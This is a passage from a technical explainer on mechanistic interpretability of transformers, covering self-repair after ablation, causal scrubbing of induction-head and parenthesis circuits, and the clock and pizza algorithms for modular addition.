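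McDougall and colleagues also found the mechanism in the head's weights, without running any text through the model. One part of the weights determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. Another part determines where the head attends. The researchers fed this part the residual stream direction that raises a given token's logit, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head then attended most strongly to the predicted token itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode and predict tokens, so a head that only attended to repetitions of the current word might also pass this test. But the match was much weaker when the researchers used the encoding of a current word instead of a prediction.

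To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowers the attended token's logit. They compared this with removing the head's direct effect entirely:

effect explained = 1 − (D with only copy suppression left ÷ D with the head's direct effect removed)

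D is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The result was 76.9%.

Most of the other 23.1% concerns the head's output. Restricting only its attention loses 4.8% of the effect, while restricting only its output loses 18.9%. Some of the lost output suppresses variants of the attended word. In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". This looks like the same function, defined slightly more broadly. The researchers did not identify what makes up the rest.

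The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's average effect on loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss can't cancel. The same restrictions often preserve more than half of the effect of heads that are not negative heads, so a score has to be well above 50% to be much evidence of copy suppression.

There is a larger gap in explaining how the head detects a prediction. When McDougall and colleagues let its attention depend only on the direction that raises a token's logit, the share of the effect explained fell to 25%. Including related words and fitting a correction for every token raised it to 61%. Another part of the residual stream, perpendicular to that direction, also guides the head's attention, but they do not know what it represents. They doubt it belongs to a separate task, because the worst failures mostly involved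 capitalized words that the head should have suppressed anyway.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any spare part. If researchers ablate the heads that promote "Mary", there is less of a prediction for head 10.7 to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed:

head's share of self-repair = change in that head's contribution ÷ sum of the changes in all later heads

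The two negative heads account for 39%. The other 61% comes from other heads, including the backup heads, which respond in the opposite way:

| | When the name movers promote a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | They attend to it more | Its logit falls |
| Backup heads | They attend to it less | Its logit rises |

Removing the name movers therefore causes two changes that help the right answer, since the negative heads attend less to Mary's name and the backup heads attend more to it. The weights of the name movers and the later heads fit this description. But the signal that normally stops the backup heads from attending to the name is still unknown. When the researchers deleted the direction in the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit, most backup heads hardly changed, so the relevant information must lie elsewhere in that output.

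### Repair by normalization

The Hydra and copy suppression studies measured compensation on narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time on a million tokens of general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many later heads in every family, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to how far the correct token's logit fell after ablation. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit.

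The last layer gave the most surprising result. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work side by side, so no component comes after the heads in the last layer. Some of these heads still showed self-repair. The only thing left that could cause it was LayerNorm, the step that rescales the stream before the unembedding. It divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation changes this factor to S′ and no other component reacts, then

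new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + change in direct effect)

and subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, or 38% of what the head contributed, without any other component changing its output.

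S′ tends to be smaller than S because components that support the same prediction often write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Ablating one head in Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, which they treat as a rough indication. They calculated this share for each token. Because it becomes extreme when the direct effect is small, they set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. Many values are at these limits, so the average could partly mean that LayerNorm more than replaces the head on about 30% of tokens and does little on the others.

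The size of this effect also depends on the score, because the formula's first term is proportional to the old logit. A 2% change in scale adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4, which is typical of the indirect object task. Normalization does not seem to create the backup heads in that task. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed, the known backups' gain in importance after the name movers were removed was still about 80% as large, while the other heads' average gain fell below zero. LayerNorm had mostly added noise to the search, and with the factors fixed, their method ranked a known backup above another head 98% of the time, up from 94%.

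### Neurons and layers that undo earlier output

Erasure can also explain self-repair in MLP layers. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. If researchers ablate the first, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this lost subtraction anti-erasure and traced much of it to individual neurons.

When a head before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that compensated most on each token was usually one that had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the single most compensating neuron replaced at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

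The largest of thousands of changes will always look important, and Rushing and Nanda don't treat these neurons as the whole explanation. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed a little, with effects that partly canceled. The top neurons also differed between prompts, and in the Pythia-160M experiment no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. There seems to be no fixed group of repair neurons, and different neurons probably erase different kinds of prediction.

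Some models show a similar opposition between whole layers without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for those in opposite directions. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never have a similarity below −0.1.

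In the open model OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer changed its correction roughly in proportion. Removing a layer should therefore also remove much of the correction that normally follows it, which would count as self-repair.

This can't be the general explanation, because the pattern is absent in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented. It is also absent in Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout prevents it in both cases. An opposing vector also doesn't have to lower the predicted token's logit, since two layers can cancel in directions that have little effect on that logit.

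### Reserve or standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda suggest that compensation might be common because of how models build their predictions. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves a running guess at the next token, and many components can do similar work. A later head does less if an early head has already copied a name. If the early head is removed, the later head copies the name instead, even though it was never trained to handle the early head's failure.

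Some evidence fits this. GPT-2's backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text even when nothing has been ablated. They also do so when researchers give them the residual stream that the ordinary name movers receive. Some heads also respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's input, its direct effect shrank.

But other heads responded to their own output by writing more of it. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models do not compensate for the removal of previous token heads and induction heads. Circuits like the one for indirect objects depend on specialized heads that work in a fixed order. Gong and colleagues later tested removals of several kinds of head, including induction heads. In 11 of 12 tests, the heads whose importance grew most tended to be the ones that carried the repair, but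 the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The hypothesis may describe name copying well but fail to describe much of the rest of the network.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that it consists of opposition already at work in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ:

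- λ = 1 is the neuron's normal value on the prompt.
- λ = 0 is halfway between its values on the true and false versions.
- λ = −1 is its value on the opposite version.

They then measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons, contributed to the answer at each dose. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should show a threshold. They found straight lines instead:

contribution of a later unit = a + γλ

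A negative slope γ means that the unit contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalization.

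This is good evidence against a threshold, and it agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads' response grows step by step as more name movers are removed. It is weaker evidence against a reserve. A unit with a = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the core signal is neutral and 2 when the signal is reversed. This unit is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, because it constantly opposes the core signal, but it is also a dormant backup by Gong and colleagues' definition, because removing it from the intact model changes nothing. We can't tell from the slope alone which description is better. A unit with a clearly negative contribution at λ = 1, like head 10.7, opposes the answer in normal operation, while one with a contribution near zero could be called a reserve.

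The heads that respond to the loss of the name movers include both kinds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured backup head 10.2 at close to zero in the intact model and 11.2 at well below zero. The proportion among all the units in a model is unknown, and it can't be estimated from Ahmad and colleagues' 52 to 16 split, because they chose units whose output visibly concerned words for truth or falsehood.

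### How the mixture changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation for lost name-copying heads into parts that add up exactly:

loss at the output = removed contribution − released suppression − response of other components − effect of normalization

When ten such heads in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Other components supplied 0.51 and weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The copy-suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so the 0.32 change removed most of their effect.

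They repeated this in six Pythia models, whose developers had trained them on the same data in the same order, and adjusted the damage so that each model lost a similar direct contribution. These are the results for four of them, in logits:

| Model | Removed | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
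| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The two smallest models ended up slightly better at the task than before the damage, for nearly opposite reasons. In the 410M model, most of the compensation was released suppression. In the 1B model, no suppression was released and other heads provided all the compensation, with a single head responsible for at least 90% of the positive response. So there is no reason to expect GPT-2 small's split of 39% and 61% in other models or tasks.

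The largest model lost 68% of the removed contribution at the output. This is compatible with the 70% recovery in Chinchilla, since McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested factual recall. But it means that compensation found in a small model may be mostly missing in a large one.

Some heads compensated even in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues selected the 34 heads that had responded most helpfully and froze them at their normal outputs. This increased the loss by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. The net response may have been smaller because helpful and harmful changes largely cancel in the sum, a possibility they leave to future work.

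To test what the responding heads react to, they also removed the damaged heads' output from the input of selected later heads only. The suppressing heads suppressed less, so they depend directly on that output. The backup heads' contribution stayed the same or fell slightly instead of rising to compensate. In Pythia, backup heads therefore seem to respond to a wider change in the computation. This is hard to reconcile with the direct influence that McDougall and colleagues inferred from the weights of GPT-2 small, unless the two models differ in this respect.

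### Whether unnatural activations are to blame

An ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and training doesn't guarantee how the model behaves there. Rushing and Nanda warn that many observed cases of self-repair could be uninteresting consequences of this, as the LayerNorm effect turned out to be. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

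Researchers can also damage the prompt instead of the network. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then corrupted some of the numbers. One model still gave the right continuation half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Five pretrained language models also often answered correctly when words were missing, replaced or misspelled. In early layers, restoring the model's normal activations at the corrupted positions affected the answer most. In later layers, restoring them at the intact positions had more effect, and eventually only restoring them at the prediction position mattered.

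This is related to self-repair but distinct from it, as Garg and Beck note. No head or layer has been removed, so there is no missing component whose direct effect one could subtract, and the intact part of the prompt often contains enough information to find the answer. They also ablated up to all eight heads in one layer of a small model and found that accuracy on corrupted sequences barely changed on average, but they did not measure whether other layers compensated. The small models had never encountered corrupted sequences in training, so a network can tolerate a kind of damage that its training never included. If a model still performs well after an ablation, that is therefore no evidence that training gave it components for self-repair.

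Milder internal damage is a better test of the warning about unnatural states. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, which left the heads working but less accurate. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately crude, but the experiment shows that models can compensate even when nothing is deleted.

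Ahmad and colleagues' doses between 1 and −1 are milder still, because they keep each core neuron between two values it takes on real prompts. The later units responded even in this range, in proportion to the dose, so compensation does not require extreme activations. However, these doses still combine a neuron value from one prompt with the rest of the activations from another.

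## Induction heads: revising a hypothesis to recover more of the loss

Wang and colleagues found missing heads by damaging a circuit that already scored well, whereas for induction heads a low score showed that something was missing. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced a stricter test of circuit explanations. A companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied the test to the standard account of these heads in a small model, and the account recovered only 35% of what the heads contribute. After five revisions, it recovered 89%.

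### The standard account

An induction head continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Dursley" and later gets as far as "Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so after the second "urs" the obvious next token is "ley". Elhage and colleagues described how two heads in successive layers can produce it:

1. A previous token head in the first layer writes at the position of the first "ley" that the token before it was "urs".
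2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer searches for a position that follows an "urs", and so attends to "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" into the prediction.

An attention head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. The query at the current position encodes what to search for, and the key at each position the head could attend to encodes what can be found there. The head attends to positions where the query and key match, and copies the value from them. In the standard account, the induction head's query and value come directly from the tokens at their positions, and its key comes from the previous token head.

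### How causal scrubbing works

Ablation tests whether a component matters. Causal scrubbing also tests what information it carries. If a component carries only one fact about the input, researchers should be able to replace its activation with one from any other input for which that fact is the same, and the model should do no worse on average. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph, in which each node stands for a part of the model and has a stated feature that this part supposedly computes.
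2. Pick a reference input and keep its correct answer for scoring.
3. Work backwards from the output. For each node, draw a random input that gives the node's feature the same value as the input already chosen for the node it feeds into.
4. For parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, draw any input at all.
5. Run the model with each branch computed from its own input, and measure the loss against the reference answer.
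6. Repeat this many times and average the loss.

If one component feeds several others, the algorithm makes a copy of it for each path, so that each copy can receive a different input. The score is then

fraction recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

where the baseline is the loss when the behavior under study has no relation to the input. The fraction can fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

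As a small example, take a model that receives a digit from 0 to 9 and correctly reports whether it is at least 3. A researcher wrongly believes that the threshold is 5, which makes the digits 0 to 4 interchangeable, and likewise 5 to 9. If the reference digit is 4, scrubbing replaces it with a random digit from 0 to 4. The model then gives the right answer for 4 only if the draw is 3 or 4, so it errs 60% of the time. It also errs 60% of the time for 3, 40% of the time for 0, 1 and 2, and never for 5 to 9:

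scrubbed error = (2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.24

Replacing the digit with a random one gives an error of 0.42, and the intact model makes no errors, so the hypothesis, with an error of 0.24, recovers (0.42 − 0.24) ÷ 0.42 = 43%. A threshold of 4 would recover 64%, and the true threshold 100%. Nearly correct thresholds get partial credit, but the researcher can't tell from the 43% alone that the threshold is wrong.

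### Five revisions

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, behaved like induction heads, and head 0.0 mostly attended to the previous token. The researchers scored predictions on web text only after tokens for which a simple repetition rule usually predicts better than word-pair statistics. On these predictions the model's loss was 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213, and every score below is a share of this 0.053 increase.

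They scrubbed the query, key and value separately and then all together. This table gives the fraction recovered:

| Version | What the induction heads may use | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The token itself for query and value, the previous token head for the key | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads on the same tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
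| 2 | The last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | The full output of four first-layer heads for query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | As version 2, but for the query, three heads count as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | As version 4, with some exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In the later versions, the separate shortfalls for query, key and value nearly add up to the joint shortfall. In version 2, they are 13, 9 and 3 points, and the joint shortfall is 24. The researchers could therefore use the separate scores to choose which input to work on, but not to identify what was missing there. They got most of their ideas from looking at attention patterns.

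Version 1 was based on the observation that many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Such a head rewrites the current token in a predictable way, and an induction head could learn to use this rewritten copy as well as the original. Version 2 accounted for context before the match. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" repeat, and an induction head might respond more strongly to two matching tokens than to one.

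Version 3 was meant to fix a flaw in the test. Versions 1 and 2 took the first-layer attention patterns from an unrelated text, on the assumption that only the average pattern matters. But heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every copy of the current token. Averaged over many texts, this looks like attention mostly to the current token, with some of the rest spread thinly over the whole sequence. The heads may never show that pattern on any one text. So the researchers left these three heads and the previous token head intact, and the score jumped to 91%.

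They were not satisfied, because leaving a head intact explains nothing about it. A hypothesis that treats everything as important recovers 100% by definition, so researchers can always reduce the remainder by claiming less. Version 4 gave up five points to make a more specific claim. All copies of a token look the same to a first-layer head in this model, since position affects where it attends but not what it copies. Attending to several copies should therefore give the same output as attending only to the current token. To test this, the researchers split each of the three heads' outputs in two:

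actual output = output if the head attended only to the current token + error

They kept the first term and took the error from another text. The query score stayed at 97%, compared with 87% in version 2, so the error hardly mattered for the query.

Version 5 dealt with irregular behavior in the previous token head. For example, after an apostrophe that takes up two tokens, the head skips back to the word before the apostrophe. The researchers listed several such cases and allowed swaps only between positions that were both regular or both irregular. They called this rule clearly somewhat wrong, since it treats different kinds of irregularity as the same, but expected it to be easy to improve.

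The revisions from the initial version to version 5 recovered 54 points, and 27 of them came in version 1. That version kept the same tokens and added only more routes by which they reach the induction heads. Half of the gain therefore came from filling in missing connections in the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had described, although a different order of revisions might have divided the points differently. The initial score was low, but some of the people who developed the standard account had guessed it roughly right when the researchers asked them.

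Version 2 comes closest to an undescribed mechanism, but its score shows only that the extra tokens matter. The heads could use them in ways other than matching longer phrases. Saanum (2025) provides better evidence that induction heads use earlier context, from a study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger language model. When a token has several earlier occurrences, some heads are biased toward the first and others toward the last, and some are affected by which tokens came before.

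Version 5 of the hypothesis left about 11% of the loss unrecovered, with the largest shortfall in the key. The researchers thought that the previous-token head varied its attention in more contexts than they had listed, and that the induction heads probably did other things besides induction. Scoring all tokens instead of the selected ones lowered the recovered fraction.

### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can recover 100%. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model that should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but always answers 2 too high. A researcher wrongly believes that the model ignores the last entry. Scrubbing then replaces that entry at random, with four equally likely results:

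| Real last entry | Replacement | Error of the scrubbed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is 2, the same as in the intact model, although half of the answers have changed. This can happen only if the intact model makes errors, since otherwise no swap could improve an answer. Language models never predict web text perfectly, so the induction scores could have the same problem.

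Looking at each example separately exposes the cancellation. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also from Redwood, averaged the absolute change in loss, so that an improvement on one token could not offset damage on another. They tested similar hypotheses on a model with the same architecture and the same head numbers:

| Hypothesis and measure | Query | Key | Value | All |
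|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, average loss | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Initial, absolute change | 49% | 53% | 64% | 28% |
| Version 1, average loss | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Version 1, absolute change | 73% | 56% | 86% | 49% |

The scores are lower throughout, especially for the key. Cancellation may explain part of the difference, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also scored all tokens and tested slightly different hypotheses about the key. The first revision still helped in both studies, but it barely improved the key score under the stricter measure. They therefore suspected that even earlier tokens mattered, much as version 2 had assumed.

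The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives a reason to prefer the average. If part of a model's behavior is noise, a measure that compares individual outputs requires researchers to explain the noise too. They would even have to explain a network with random weights that does nothing interesting. Averaging lets noise cancel, but it also lets the effects of real mechanisms cancel. Researchers therefore can't tell from a large gap between the two measures whether they have missed noise or real mechanisms.

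In the same appendix, a false hypothesis makes a model look much better than it is. The model has to guess a bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so it guesses. In hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it abstains. Suppose researchers hypothesize that the model can compute the bit in hard rounds. This allows scrubbing to replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct bit. The scrubbed model then answers half of the hard rounds, always correctly. With equally many easy and hard rounds, its average rises from 0.25 points to about 2.6, because the replacements were chosen to match the correct answers.

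### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research also scrubbed a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers already had a detailed account, in which some heads check whether the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of both symbols, and another head checks whether any parenthesis closes before it opens. The broad version of this account recovered 88%, and 93% after they added the check on the first symbol. The score fell to 72% when they also specified how earlier parts of the model supply these heads, so, as with induction, a more exact description of the mechanism left more unexplained.

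Part of this remainder came from how the test combined inputs. The head that detects misplaced parentheses marks a string as unbalanced if there is a fault at any position. Scrubbing drew the input at each position from a different string, so one misleading draw among up to 40 could cause a false alarm. This version recovered 77% of the loss. When the researchers split each position's input into four parts and drew those separately, the score rose to 84%, even though a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. They concluded that mixing the parts had diluted the misleading signals, and did not count the rise as support for the more specific hypothesis.

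The induction and parenthesis percentages are also on different scales. For parentheses, the baseline was the model's loss after shuffling the correct answers, which was 4.30 because the model is confident even when it is wrong. Recovering 72% meant a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that always gave this probability would have a loss of about 0.57, so the scrubbed model had a higher loss than a program that ignores its input. One of the researchers acknowledged this but still thought the result meaningful, because the scrubbed model was overconfident and adjusting its confidence would probably bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

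### What the recovered fraction can establish

A low score refutes the hypothesis as stated, including its assumptions about which inputs researchers may mix. Beyond the problem of false hypotheses that score well, Redwood's researchers acknowledged several limits of the method:

- If no other input in the dataset shares a feature, scrubbing has nothing to swap and cannot test a claim about it.
- Scrubbing does not look inside a node. If researchers describe a part of the model only as sorting a list, any sorting algorithm passes.
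- In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

The researchers suspected that no efficient test could reject every false explanation. As a partial remedy, they proposed letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. For parentheses, an opponent could have required the four parts of each input to stay together, which would have brought the score back from 84% to 77%. The researchers did not know how to handle an opponent who divides up the model in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis.

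Whether a hypothesis is accepted also depends on the test. *A comparison of causal scrubbing* examined it alongside two related tests and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Even so, Barez and colleagues still listed causal scrubbing in 2026 as one of two popular ways to check a circuit causally.

Its developers became more doubtful. A few months after publication, one of them wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have accepted an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but could not say whether a lower score meant the explanation was mostly right with small gaps or useless. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the negative results the work's main contribution. Those results had helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research, and he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful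 explanations outside toy models. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two small networks, especially since five revisions improved the explanation of one of them. But the need for those revisions gives his doubt some support, because the model had only 16 heads and researchers thought they understood the behavior.

The induction results also do not necessarily carry over to larger models. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that "induction head" has two definitions, one based on the two-step mechanism found in two-layer models and one based on how a head behaves on repeated random tokens. A head in a large model can meet the behavioral definition without using that mechanism.

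The developer who doubted the numbers wanted to judge explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs on which a model fails. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models in which almost all weights are zero. One model had the task of closing a Python list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit measured nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. On a long list the average should shrink, so the model should close too few brackets. The intact model made this error, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

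## Small models with a known algorithm: modular addition and finding the maximum

Researchers know every right answer to an arithmetic task, so a complete explanation of a model's behavior on it has a fixed target. Language models have no such target because nobody can list the right continuations of all web text. For arithmetic, researchers can also train small models and often run them on every possible input, so they can directly examine what an explanation fails to account for.

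### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the model trained on 30% of them.

The algorithm they found in the weights treats numbers as angles. For two inputs a and b:

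1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same with b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), again by a trigonometric identity.
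4. The model adds up these cosines over several frequencies, and the answer with the largest sum gets the highest logit.

A cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 for the right answer because a+b−c is then 0 or 113. But with one frequency, some wrong answers come very close. The model used five key frequencies, which mostly disagree about the wrong answers. These are the cosines for 60 + 70, with equal weight for each frequency (the trained model weights them somewhat differently):

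| Frequency | c = 17 (right) | c = 9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the model's logits. A simple formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the MLP layer's 512 neurons, but 85% or less in the other 79. The embedding also contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the model hardly use.

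To find out whether the other 5% of the logit variance matters, Nanda and colleagues split the logits into waves of different frequencies and removed some of them. Removing any key frequency raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss on new pairs by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, and by between 70% and 74% in four more models trained from different random starting points. Removing the key frequencies from those four models raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, above the roughly 4.7 that uniform guessing would give.

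Without the 5%, the model became more confident in the right answers, so on balance the removed waves had interfered. If they had carried part of the algorithm, the model should have done worse without them. An improvement like this isn't always good evidence that the removed part was useless. Removing GPT-2's negative heads also raises its score on identifying indirect objects, although at least one of those heads is useful on other text. The addition model has no other task, so the removed waves could still have been useful only on the pairs it trained on, where they had been useful earlier in training.

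### Restricted and excluded loss

The model quickly got its training pairs right but did badly on all others. Only after about 10,000 passes through the training data did its accuracy on new pairs rise, quite suddenly, to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda and colleagues followed it with two measures:

restricted loss = loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits

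excluded loss = loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed

Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them. Low excluded loss means the model still relies on memorization, and low restricted loss means the trigonometric algorithm works.

| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
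|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle period, the model was already building the algorithm, but memorization prevented this from showing in its accuracy on new pairs. Keeping only the key frequencies improved that accuracy. If removing a part improves the score, that is evidence that the part does not belong to the algorithm, but it can still be a separate mechanism. Here the removed part was memorization, most of which the model later lost. Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, because the algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does.

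Barez and colleagues report that later researchers explained grokking as a competition between these two solutions and used that explanation to correctly predict new effects, such as "ungrokking", in which a network returns to memorization when training continues on too few examples. But researchers can compute restricted and excluded loss only after training, because they need the finished model to know which frequencies to keep.

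### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar models on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them don't use the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The clock requires multiplication, as in cos(wa)cos(wb), which attention can do. One of their models had all its attention weights fixed at a constant, so its attention couldn't multiply, and it learned a different algorithm that they call the pizza.

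The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint gives half the sum, or the point opposite, and the MLP layer then doubles the angle. For this it needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The two algorithms predict different logits:

clock: logit of c ∝ cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: logit of c ∝ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

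The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. When the two numbers lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the algorithm can't determine their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8.

Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention model. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, and the pizza formula explained 99%. If they had tried only the clock formula, they might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise. But the logit of the right answer clearly varied with the difference a−b, which should not happen under the clock formula, and this was one of their reasons to look for another algorithm.

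Across one-layer models with different widths and amounts of attention, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left most of the others for later study, so there may be more algorithms to find. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues, however, that the clock and the pizza are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. Similarly, in the table for 60 + 70, each frequency leaves several answers plausible, but only one answer is plausible at every frequency.

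### When the wrong formula fits better

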